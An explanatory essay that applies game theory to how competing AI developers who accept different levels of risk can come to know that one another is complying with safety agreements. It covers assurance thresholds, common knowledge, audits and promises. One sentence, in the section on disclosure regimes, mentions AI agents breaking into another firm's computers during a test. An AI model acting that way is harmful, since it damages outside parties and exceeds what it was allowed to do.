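# How Parties That Disagree About Acceptable AI Risk Can Come to Know That Each Is Complying

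## What it means to know that others are complying

Companies and states competing to build advanced AI sometimes promise one another to limit its dangers, for instance by testing every model before release or by slowing development. A party that cannot see whether the others are keeping such a promise has a reason to break it. This problem became public on September 12, 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). In theory any of them could have slowed down alone, but their proposals depended on the others joining in (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had set out the plan that the others endorsed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic unconditionally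 to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. But the limit on speed, which was the point of the plan, depended on other companies and governments.

### Knowing, and knowing that the others know

*Compliance* means doing what an agreement requires. A company that has agreed to test each new model for its ability to help build biological weapons complies if it runs the test, whether or not anybody watches. Knowing that the company has complied is a separate matter, and the other parties' knowledge can be more or less complete.

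A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group when everyone in the group knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who arrive for class, each knowing that the instructor will be late but perhaps thinking that no one else knows. When one student mentions it aloud, the fact becomes *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

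The same difference can arise between two AI companies. Suppose an inspector finds that both are complying and privately tells each one about the other. Each company now knows that both are complying, but the first cannot rule out that the second has heard nothing and still suspects it of cheating. The inspector can remove that doubt by announcing both findings with both companies in the room.

Publicly stating what everyone already knows can change what people do, as the encyclopedia's barbecue puzzle shows. In one version, two diners have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so everyone at the table already knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring, nobody moves. Each messy diner then reasons that if her own face were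 clean, the other would have seen no messy faces and wiped her own at once, so her own face must be messy. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. Without the announcement, neither could have inferred anything from the other's inaction.

The content of a public statement determines what it makes common knowledge. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". It probably did, but everyone can share a wish to slow down and still keep racing. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made a similar point more harshly in September. According to Berkowitz,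 he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, it would show that their appeal was a bid for regulation in their own favor.

### Two developers and a threshold

An example with invented numbers can show how sure a party needs to be that the other is complying. Two frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models), A and B, have agreed on a safeguard. Each must decide whether to comply or to race without seeing the other's decision. They compete for a prize worth 10. If both comply or both race, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2.

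Racing also endangers both parties. The chance of a catastrophe is 0 if both comply, 0.2 if one races and 0.3 if both race, and in a catastrophe each party loses L, here 20 in the same units as the prize. The zero is a simplification, since careful developers can fail too. We also assume that the odds depend on conduct, an assumption that people in the industry share. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern the technology, and rejects the idea that it is a throw of dice with fixed odds.

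Each party's payoff is its share of the prize minus the chance of catastrophe times L:

- both comply: 5 − 0 × 20 = 5
- race alone: 8 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- comply alone: 2 − 0.2 × 20 = −2
- both race: 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −1

In the table A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 5, 5 | −2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −2 | −1, −1 |

A does better by complying if B complies (5 against 4) and by racing if B races (−1 against −2). The same is true for B. This is an *assurance game*, in which each party prefers to match the other's choice.

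The two stable outcomes are therefore that both parties comply or that both race, since in either case a party that changes its choice alone loses 1. So the developers can get stuck in a race that leaves each of them 6 worse off than joint compliance would, even if they agree entirely about how bad it is.

Now let p be the probability, in A's eyes, that B complies. A expects

- from complying: 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2
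- from racing: 4p − 1(1 − p) = 5p − 1

A's *assurance threshold* is the lowest probability p of B's compliance at which complying is at least as good for A as racing. Complying is worth 7p − 2 to A and racing is worth 5p − 1, so the threshold is p = 1/2. At p = 0.4, racing is worth 1.0 and complying 0.8, so A races, although it would much prefer that both comply. At p = 0.6, complying is worth 2.2 and racing 2.0, so A complies.

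The threshold depends on what A loses by complying when B races and what A loses by racing when B complies, both 1 here. It equals the first loss divided by the sum of the two, so it rises when A would lose more from being cheated and falls when A would lose more from a needless race.

A *prisoner's dilemma* is a harder case, because each party gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both complied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a version from David Hume, in which two farmers need each other's help at harvest and their corn ripens at different times. The farmer with the later crop sees that once she has helped her neighbor, he will have nothing left to gain from helping her. So she does not help, he does not help either, and corn rots in both fields. More information would not help the farmers, because they fail to cooperate precisely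 when each predicts the other correctly. The two developers would face the same problem if they stood to lose sufficiently less than 20 in a catastrophe. Inspectors who only reported who was racing would then do no good unless a penalty followed.

### Where the assurance game comes from

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, writing in the 1750s about how people first learned to cooperate, imagined a group hunting a deer. The hunt succeeds only if every hunter stays at his post, but one leaves to chase a passing hare because he gives no thought to tomorrow and does not much care what his companions lose. Game theorists turned this into the "stag hunt", in which a hunter can catch a hare alone but needs the others to catch the stag. In their version, he leaves because he doubts that the others will stay. This version fits AI developers who say they want an agreement, though someone who doubts their motives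 might think Rousseau's fits better.

The name comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who described "the assurance problem" in a 1967 article on saving and investment, *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*; the phrase "assurance game" came later. Sen compared it with what he called the isolation paradox, a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, explains that in the isolation paradox breaking the rule is always best for the individual, while in the assurance problem following it is best if and only if all the others follow it. Hammond adds that anyone who cares about the common good should want to turn isolation paradoxes into assurance problems. For AI, this would be the purpose of fines, liability and conditions of market access. Even if these measures succeed, the parties still need confidence in one another.

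Sen's condition that *all* the others follow the rule is demanding in a large group. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). In a hypothetical case, a single racer among the six would be enough to make racing best for the rest, and each company would need an even chance that the other five all complied. If their choices were independent, each company would have to put the probability that any given one of the others complied at about 0.87, because 0.87 to the fifth power is roughly one half. With only one other company, a probability of 0.5 would be enough.

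### Why each party's beliefs matter to the other

Before A can raise its probability that B will comply to one half, it has to consider what B believes about A. Evidence of B's good character is not enough, because even if B is honest and dreads a catastrophe as much as A does, B will still race if it thinks the probability that A will comply is below one half. B's belief about A depends in turn on what B thinks A believes about B.

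Thomas Schelling, the economist and strategist, illustrated this regress with a couple who lose each other in a department store. The husband should go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that his wife will go there, and she will go only if she is confident enough that he will. Common knowledge that both were going there would settle the matter. Game theorists have formal results on whether something weaker would also be enough.

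If B has made a single choice that it cannot reverse, A needs only an inspector's report that B complied, and the regress is unnecessary. But a safety agreement runs for years, and an inspection covers only the months before it. Whether B complies next quarter depends on what B then expects of A, so A can't rely on a past report to predict B's compliance unless B has also learned that A is complying.

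### Two disagreements about risk

Parties to an AI agreement can disagree about how much danger from AI is acceptable, and also about how much risk of being cheated is acceptable. People often confuse these two disagreements in public debate.

In the first disagreement, *acceptable risk* is the chance of serious harm from AI that a party will accept in return for AI's benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that a 10% risk of a catastrophic outcome was not acceptable, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. In the same week Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Altman was describing what he would tolerate, while Hubinger was describing what he expects. Two people who share Hubinger's estimate can still disagree about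 how much risk is acceptable, and Altman's remark leaves open whether he would accept 5%. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who is more optimistic about AI, opposed any coordinated slowdown, as ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). By December OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on measuring but still not on the limit, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026).

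The other disagreement is about exposure to rivals. Amodei wants AI to slow down, but he holds that companies in democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow by more, he argues, Chinese projects that don't observe the same limit will pull ahead. This argument concerns what happens to a party that complies alone, and gives no reason to think AI is safer than he otherwise believes.

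The two-developer example shows how the disagreements come apart. Keep the odds of catastrophe and L as they were, but let a lone racer take 8.5 of the prize and leave 1.5. Racing alone now pays 4.5 and complying alone −2.5. A loses 1.5 by complying when B races and only 0.5 by racing when B complies, so its threshold rises from 1/2 to 3/4. A fears catastrophe exactly as much as before and needs far better evidence about B before it will comply. (The separation is not complete, because L enters the payoffs too, and so a party's view of the danger also moves its threshold.)

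A company that races because it distrusts its rivals may look from outside like one that races because it thinks the danger is small. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because inspections could persuade the distrustful company to slow down, but even thorough ones would give the unworried company no reason to.

### Ways of finding out

AI researchers saw much of this early. Competition could create a collective action problem over responsible development, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019): each company might prefer to be careful and believe it cannot afford to be. A summary of that work by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), lists five factors that make cooperation more likely, and they fit the example closely. Four of them concern its payoffs:

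- "shared upside" is the 5 that each party gets when both comply
- "low exposure" means that complying alone costs less than it does at −2
- "low advantage" means that racing alone pays less than 4
- "shared downside" concerns the −1 that each gets when both race, and the worse that outcome looks, the less tempting a race becomes

Any of these changes lowers the threshold. If complying alone had a payoff of −1.5, for example, the threshold would fall to 1/3. Askell and her co-authors illustrate low exposure with the European rule against lead solder in electronics. A manufacturer that broke the rule could not sell in the EU, so its cheating did little harm to those that obeyed. The remaining factor, "high trust", raises p without changing the threshold.

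Parties can raise p in several ways. One is a *disclosure regime*, a set of rules or pledges under which they publish or report their own safety practices, test results and incidents. For example, under the incident-reporting rules that OpenAI called for in September 2026, a company whose AI agents broke into another firm's computers during a test would have to report the break-in. The weakness of a disclosure regime is that the information comes from the party with the most reason to slant it.

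*Verification* means checking a party's compliance without relying on its word. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan are meant to check in this way whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments. They would have continuing access much like that of employees, including badges and company laptops. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

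In a *joint audit*, the parties carry out the examination together, each examines the other, or an auditor they all accept examines everyone. The American nuclear industry has something close to the last arrangement. After the accident at Three Mile Island, it created and funded INPO, which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Such an auditor can verify compliance, but the audit becomes joint only if the other companies accept the auditor and learn what it found.

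An imperfect audit can still be useful. Suppose A gives B's compliance a probability of 0.4, just too low for A to comply, and an auditor then clears B. If the auditor never accuses a complying company and catches half of the racing ones, A's estimate rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.57, and A should comply. Catching a third of them would have raised the estimate to 0.5, which is just enough. But B's estimate of A's compliance does not change until B learns that A has seen the result.

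## Why shared goals are not enough: results from game theory

After A sees an auditor's report on B, A can tell B so, B can confirm that it got the message, and A can confirm the confirmation. Game theorists and computer scientists have shown that for some parties no number of these exchanges will provide enough assurance, even if both want the same outcome and each knows that the other wants it. They have also worked out what does help.

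The philosopher David Lewis brought common knowledge into modern theory with *Convention* (1969), a book about practices that people keep up without a signed agreement, such as driving on one side of the road. Each driver keeps right because she expects the others to, and she expects them to expect it of her. The economist Robert Aumann gave the idea a mathematical definition in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). The definition begins with every situation that fits what A has seen. For each of these, it adds the situations that B could not rule out if it were the true one, then those that A could not rule out in turn, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in all of these situations, including any that both parties are sure are not the real one.

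Aumann used the definition of common knowledge to prove that two people with the same prior probabilities must give an event the same probability if their current estimates are common knowledge. Two AI companies that keep disagreeing openly about the chance of a catastrophe therefore either started from different priors or don't reason as the theorem requires. They may have to cooperate without ever agreeing about the danger.

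### The coordinated attack

The classic illustration of how hard it is to reach common knowledge comes from computer science, where the parties are machines that exchange messages over unreliable lines. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe two generals whose divisions are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. They have no plan in advance, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will. A messenger needs an hour to cross the valley and may be captured. On the night of the story, every messenger gets through.

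General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. A doesn't know whether the message arrived, so B has to confirm. B knows that A won't attack without the confirmation but doesn't know whether it arrived, so A has to confirm in turn. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge about what the other general knows, but its sender doesn't know that it arrived.

A short proof shows that this never ends, even if the generals trust each other. Suppose some plan lets them attack after a certain number of delivered messages, and no plan works with fewer. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. So the last message was unnecessary, and a plan with one fewer would have worked, which contradicts the assumption.

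One could object that real generals would settle for being nearly sure, and Halpern and Moses agree that a plan that works with high probability is easy to find. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) gives one for a version in which only the first general knows whether the enemy is unprepared. The first general attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second attacks after receiving at least one message. If one messenger in a hundred goes missing, both generals attack in 99% of the cases where the enemy is unprepared. But this plan assumes that the generals follow orders, whereas an AI company that has sent its message and heard nothing back will decide for itself what to do next.

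### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) replaces the generals with players who each act in their own interest, given what they know. The two developers with L = 20, whose assurance threshold is 1/2, can be the players in this game.

Suppose now that the safeguard they have agreed on has a 10% chance of being useless, and that only A learns whether it is. If it is useless, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.3 whatever they do, and racing gives each developer a payoff 3 higher than complying, regardless of the other's choice. If the safeguard works, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message fails with probability e, here 0.01. Each developer sees how many messages its own computer has sent and received, and then chooses whether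 to race or comply.

If A learns that the safeguard is useless, it races. If B receives nothing, either the safeguard is useless (probability 0.1) or it works and the first message failed (probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009). Given that B has received nothing, the probability that the safeguard is useless is 0.1 / 0.109, or about 0.92. At best, B would gain 1 by complying if the safeguard works and lose 3 if it is useless, so B races.

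Next take A when it knows that the safeguard works and has sent its message, but has had no reply. Either the message failed, which has probability e, or it arrived and the reply failed, which has probability (1 − e)e. The chance that A's own message failed is therefore

e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e),

which is about 0.5025 here and more than half for any e above zero. If the message failed, B has heard nothing and races. A can give B's compliance a probability of at most 0.4975, which is below its threshold, so A races too.

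The same calculation applies to B when it has received one message, sent a confirmation and heard nothing more. B's confirmation more likely than not failed to arrive, in which case A has no reply and races, so B races too. The same reasoning applies after each further message. Both developers therefore race even after twenty deliveries, when each knows that the safeguard works, knows that the other knows, and so on through many further levels.

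With L = 20 and a probability of 0.4975, racing is worth 1.487 and complying 1.482, a difference so small that a sensible company might ignore it. But the threshold in this example is 30/L − 1, which changes quickly with L. At L = 18 it is 2/3, and a developer that has received no reply does 0.30 better by racing than by complying. At L = 24 the threshold is only 1/4. Since 0.4975 is well above that, a developer that has sent its first message and received no reply can comply, and the induction stops there.

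The induction also depends on how B interprets silence. B races when it hears nothing because silence is more likely to mean that the safeguard is useless than that a message was lost. Morris and Shin assume that a lost message is rarer than the bad case (here, a useless safeguard), and the worked version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the bad case a probability of 0.51. If the safeguard had only one chance in a thousand of being useless, silence would usually mean a lost message. B could then comply without hearing anything, provided it expected A to comply, and the induction would not start.

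Morris and Shin trace the failure to two features of the game. The parties cannot commit beforehand to a rule for when to act, and their interests differ when only one of them acts. The second feature is easy to miss when both developers want joint compliance. If just one complies, the racer gets 4 and the complier gets −2, so each would much rather be the racer. If they pooled their winnings, each would get 1 in that case, and complying would beat racing whatever the other did. So besides sharing a favorite outcome, the developers would also have to share the losses when only one complies.

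### Common p-belief and public events

The main reply to Rubinstein's result is that a long chain of confirmations is a poor approximation to common knowledge, and that common p-belief is a better one. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone assigns it at least probability p, everyone assigns at least probability p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced the idea to game theory. As Morris and Shin state the result, if each party strictly prefers to stick to an outcome when the payoffs are common knowledge, the outcome also holds when the payoffs are common p-belief, for some p below 1.

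If two developers are sure that the safeguard works and doubt only each other, the p they need is the assurance threshold. Suppose that threshold is 1/2, and each developer complies whenever it is common 1/2-belief that the safeguard works. When this common belief holds, each developer assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to its holding, and therefore to the other's compliance, which is enough for both to comply. A developer that also doubted the safeguard would need a higher p.

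In the electronic mail game this condition never holds. Each delivery adds a level of knowledge, but the party waiting for a reply still believes the probability that its last message arrived is less than 1/2. Morris and Shin show that removing the confirmations solves the problem. A sends one message and expects no answer, so it learns nothing from silence. It still believes with probability 0.99 that the message arrived, so it complies. If B receives the message, it knows both that the safeguard works and that A is complying. It is then common 0.99-belief that the safeguard works. The two exchange less information than before but do much better, complying together in 99% of the cases where complying can benefit them.

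Public events work in the same way. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Michael Chwe explains ceremonies as ways of producing common knowledge. People at a coronation see the new king and see one another watching. Chwe gives the same explanation for meeting places where people sit in a circle facing inward, and for Super Bowl advertisements for products that people want only if others buy them too. Suppose two chief executives hear an inspector's findings in the same room, and each is 95% sure that the other is listening. Then each is 95% sure that both heard, and 95% sure that the other is 95% sure of this. The figure doesn't fall from one level to the next, because every level depends on the same event. With private messages, each level depends on a separate message, which adds a new doubt.

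The event has to include everyone. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to more than two players who meet in public but never all together. Six companies that met in overlapping groups of three could have the same problem even if every meeting went well.

Uncertainty about timing can also prevent coordination. Morris and Shin imagine generals whose messages always arrive, either immediately or after a short delay. The generals have no common clock, and they suffer losses for every moment that one of them attacks alone. The first general wants to wait until the second has certainly started, and the second doesn't want to start before the first. No pair of starting times suits both, so neither ever attacks. Halpern and Moses point out that a shared clock solves this problem if messages are timestamped and arrive within a known time limit. For a pause in AI training, this favors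 a fixed starting date over a promise to stop as soon as the other side does.

Common p-belief works when the parties choose between a few options, such as complying and racing, but it can fail when they choose from a continuous range. In an example from Morris and Shin, two friends want to meet on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, but they care most about turning up at the same spot. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is right 99% of the time. Each moves slightly toward the middle in case the forecast is wrong, and then slightly more because the other will have moved. With a 1% error, each full round of this reasoning shrinks the distance between the dry-weather spot and the wet-weather spot by about 4%, so the only stable plan is to ignore the weather and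 always meet at the same place. Developers who each adjusted their pace to a private estimate of the danger might face the same difficulty. A cruder rule, such as a fixed limit, would be easier to coordinate on.

### Slight doubts about the payoffs

Parties can also lack common knowledge when no messages are involved. Two developers that study the dangers of AI separately will arrive at slightly different figures, and neither will know exactly what the other found. van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, call such a situation a global game. They proved that with two players and two options each, as the errors in the players' information shrink toward zero, rational players must end up at the *risk-dominant* outcome. In a symmetric game, this is the outcome a player should aim for if it thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option. Joint compliance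 is risk-dominant if the assurance threshold is below 1/2, and joint racing is risk-dominant if it is above 1/2.

In the two-developer example, let the uncertain quantity be L, the loss in a catastrophe. Whatever the other does, each developer does best to race if L is below 15 and to comply if L is above 30. Between 15 and 30, joint compliance and joint racing are both stable if L is common knowledge. Suppose instead that each developer has its own estimate of L, with a small error, and that before getting it, each thought all values in a wide range equally likely.

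A developer with an estimate below 15 races. One with an estimate of exactly 15 thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be lower or higher, so it assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to the rival racing. At L = 15 it would comply only if it were certain that the rival would too, so it races, as does a developer with a slightly higher estimate. Both developers can work this out, so the boundary below which they race moves up. At 16, a developer needs a probability of 0.875 that its rival will comply, but a developer on the boundary still assigns no more than 1/2. The boundary keeps rising until L = 20, where the required probability is 1/2. The same reasoning, starting at 30 and working down, extends compliance to 20.

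So at L = 19 both developers race, even if their estimates are nearly perfect and joint compliance would leave each of them 5.7 better off. At L = 21 both comply, though they gain only slightly more from it, 6.3 each. At 19 neither believes that L could be below 15, but each has to consider what the other thinks it believes, and repeating this reasoning leads to cases where racing is best. If both worked from a single published estimate, this reasoning would no longer apply and joint compliance at L = 19 would be stable again, though so would joint racing.

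Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) applies the method to hunters who each have a private estimate of how many hares are in the forest. If there are n hunters and the stag escapes when any one of them leaves, a hunter on the boundary between staying and leaving assigns a probability of only 1/n to all the others staying. Six hunters will therefore stay only if a hare is worth less than a sixth of a share of the stag. Six AI companies in the same position would need a threshold below 1/6, rather than the 1/2 that applies to two.

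How much weight these results deserve for AI depends on what kind of uncertainty the developers face. In the global game, they have noisy information about something that affects them all. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each have a small, independent chance of meeting an especially tempting hare. Cooperation can then survive, because a hunter who is tempted learns nothing about whether the others are. If A thinks there is a 2% chance that a private cash crisis will push B into racing, A can still be 98% confident that B will comply. Uncertainty about the danger of AI is of the first kind, since every developer is estimating the same danger. Companies probably face both kinds at once, and van Damme and Carlsson hold that the choice of model must depend on the particular case.

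A threshold below 1/2 also makes the quality of communication less important. Morris and Shin report a result by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris for parties that share a prior. If a fact has probability 1 − d and p is below 1/2, the fact is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − d(1 − p)/(1 − 2p), whatever messages the parties exchange, if any. If the safeguard has a 5% chance of being useless and p = 1/4, this minimum is 0.925. It falls to 0.725 at p = 0.45, and at p = 1/2 the result guarantees nothing. Measures that bring the threshold well below 1/2, such as protecting a party that complies alone, may therefore do more for an agreement than a better hotline.

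### What a promise tells the other party

The parties could also promise to comply. In an assurance game, each wants to keep its promise if it expects the other to do the same. But Aumann argued in 1990 that an agreement to aim for the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do". *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes this conclusion and tests the argument experimentally.

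*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) sets out the argument with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. If both hunt the stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts the stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8, because she has the rabbits to herself. Artemis promises to hunt the stag. If she expects Calliope to believe her, she does better by keeping her word, which gets her 9 rather than 8. Farrell and Rabin call such a promise *self-committing*. A promise is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true. Artemis's promise isn't, because even if she intends to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to go after the stag, which raises Artemis's own payoff from 7 to 8. She would make the same promise either way, so Calliope learns nothing from it.

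The two developers are in the same position. If its rival complies, a developer that intends to comply gains 7 and one that intends to race gains 5, so either would promise to comply. By Aumann's argument, when the leaders of four AI companies endorsed slower development in September 2026, their rivals learned nothing about which of the four would slow down.

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to get the hunters to choose the stag. One reason to agree with them is that the argument applies best to people who already expect to be disbelieved. If Artemis thinks her promise will persuade Calliope to hunt the stag, she does better to keep it, because she gets 9 instead of 8. She has a reason to break it only if she thinks the probability that Calliope will hunt the stag is below 7/8. Where people normally believe promises,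 a speaker expects to be believed and so has reason to keep her word, which gives others reason to keep believing promises. General disbelief sustains itself equally well. With L = 20 a developer needs a probability of only 1/2, so a modest amount of trust could be enough to start the habit of believing promises.

Farrell and Rabin also cite antitrust law. When one company invites another to restrict output, the invitation has the same flaw as Artemis's promise, since the speaker gains from the other's restraint whatever it plans to do itself. Yet the law doesn't let competitors talk freely about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law. They add that such an invitation would become self-signaling if the punishment for cheating left the cheat worse off than it would have been with no deal. A developer that meant to race would then prefer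 no agreement, so the others could treat its signature as evidence that it didn't mean to race. This works only if somebody would catch the cheat. If L is below 15, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma without penalties, in which a promise isn't even self-committing.

### Limits on reasoning and repeated play

These theorems assume that players reason without limit and expect each other to do the same. In the electronic mail game, a developer will conclude that it should race even after ten messages have been delivered only if it works through all the earlier cases and believes its rival has too. A developer that follows only three steps, and thinks its rival does no better, finds no argument against complying once several messages have arrived. Experiments are needed to show how far people actually carry such reasoning. The theorems also assume that players know the payoffs in each case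 and the exact rate at which messages fail, and that they start from the same prior. Rival companies know none of these things precisely about each other, and states probably know even less.

The games so far are also played only once. Suppose the two developers with L = 20 play four times, once a quarter, and each reliably learns after every quarter what the other did. Each chooses between two plans, racing throughout or complying until the rival races and then racing for the rest of the year.

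- If both follow the cautious plan, each gets 20.
- If both race throughout, each gets −4.
- If only one is cautious, it gets −2 and then −1 three times, or −5 in all, while its rival gets 4 and then −1 three times, or 1 in all.

A developer that is cautious against a racer now loses 1, and one that races against a cautious rival loses 19. The threshold is 1/20, so a developer needs only a 5% chance that the other is cautious to make caution worthwhile. If neither could see what the other had done until the end of the year, each loss would be four times what it was in the single game, and the threshold would return to 1/2. Prompt inspection therefore makes it much safer to comply first, even before it has produced any evidence about the rival. But this fails if a single quarter of racing could produce a permanent lead or a catastrophe, because racing in return would then come too late.

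## How parties that accept different risks can assure one another

In the model so far, both developers lose the same amount, L, in a catastrophe. But one developer may think a catastrophe is far worse than losing the race, while the other thinks it is only somewhat worse and so will accept a larger chance of catastrophe. This difference changes how much assurance each developer needs and can make it harder to keep an agreement that both want.

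### How the threshold depends on L

If its rival complies, a developer gets 5 by complying and 8 − 0.2L by racing, so racing costs it 0.2L − 3. If its rival races, it gets 2 − 0.2L by complying and 5 − 0.3L by racing, so complying costs it 3 − 0.1L. The assurance threshold is the second cost divided by the sum of the two:

(3 − 0.1L) / 0.1L = 30/L − 1

As in the global game, a developer complies whatever it believes about its rival if L is above 30, races whatever it believes if L is below 15, and needs assurance in between. Within that range, the less a developer worries about a catastrophe, the more assurance it needs. The threshold is 0.875 at L = 16 and 0.25 at L = 24. A more worried developer has more to lose if the agreement fails, but it also has more to lose by adding its own racing to its rival's, so it has a reason to hold back even when it doubts that its rival is complying.

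That reason disappears if a second racer adds no danger. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is already 0.3 when one developer races. A developer that complies alone then ends up 3 worse off than if it had raced, however large L is, and the threshold becomes 10/L. A developer with L = 40, which would have complied alone before, needs a probability of 0.25 that its rival will comply. Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead fits this version better, because he fears AI and expects a rival to create the danger anyway.

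Believing that a catastrophe is more likely has the same effect on a developer's payoffs as a larger L. If a developer with L = 16 believes that every chance in the example is 1.5 times as high, it has the same payoffs as one with L = 24. Outsiders may find it hard to tell the two apart, though research can change a developer's estimate of the odds more easily than how much it cares about the outcome.

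Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use both kinds of change to argue that states shouldn't race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain). They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, joint racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower the payoff of joint racing to 1, because racing makes catastrophes more likely, and the payoff of racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. With these payoffs, racing no longer beats restraint if the other state holds back. They intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, but taken literally, the final numbers give a threshold of exactly 1, like that of a developer with L = 15, so a state that accepted the whole argument might still race if it had any doubt about its rival.

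### A pair with unequal thresholds

Suppose A has L = 16 and B has L = 24. Both prefer joint compliance, which gives each of them 5, to joint racing, which gives A 0.2 and B −2.2. If each initially thinks the other is equally likely to comply or race, B is already willing to comply, but A needs an audit of B that never accuses a complying company and catches at least 86% of racing ones. Most of the checking should therefore be of B, even though B is the more careful of the two, and B may have to give auditors more access than A does.

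Joint racing is the risk-dominant outcome here, even though both thresholds are below 1. In a symmetric game, this would follow from a threshold above 1/2. When the parties differ, the more general rule is to multiply what each party would lose by deviating alone from an outcome, and the outcome with the larger product is risk-dominant. By deviating alone from joint compliance, A would lose 0.2 and B would lose 1.8, which gives a product of 0.36. By deviating alone from joint racing, A would lose 1.4 and B would lose 0.6, which gives a product of 0.84.

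The rule becomes simpler in terms of thresholds. A party's losses from complying alone and from racing alone are in the ratio t to 1 − t, where t is its threshold. Joint compliance is therefore risk-dominant if

(1 − t₁)(1 − t₂) > t₁t₂

Multiplying out the left side and canceling t₁t₂ leaves 1 − t₁ − t₂ > 0, so the two thresholds must sum to less than 1. Here they sum to 1.125. If A's L stays at 16, B's would have to be above 26.7.

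Two developers who both had L = 20, the average of 16 and 24, would be exactly on the boundary. Spreading the two values apart pushes the pair toward racing, because lowering L raises the threshold more than raising L by the same amount lowers it. Disagreement about risk can therefore do harm even when the parties' average level of worry stays the same.

The electronic mail game shows why the sum matters. Suppose that 1% of A's messages fail and 4% of B's. When A is waiting for a reply, it gives a probability of 0.80 that its last message arrived, because B's reply is more likely to have been lost. When B is waiting, it gives a probability of only 0.19 that its own last message arrived. These probabilities sum to just under 1, as they would for any other small failure rates. To hold back from racing, A needs a probability of 0.875 and B needs 0.25, so both race however many messages get through.

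Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, prove that their guarantee for thresholds below 1/2, which applies when the bad case is rare, also covers pairs with unequal thresholds that sum to less than 1. They show that the same condition is sufficient in larger groups, where each party's threshold is the probability it needs that all the others will comply. If one of six companies is unworried about the risk and has a threshold of 0.875, the other five thresholds must average less than 0.025 to meet the condition. The guarantee can still hold in some groups that don't meet the condition.

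### What monitoring adds

Now suppose that if one developer races while the other complies, the complying developer finds out in time with probability m and starts racing too. The value of m depends on how good the checks are and on the *response window*, the time a complying party has to respond after a rival secretly starts cheating.

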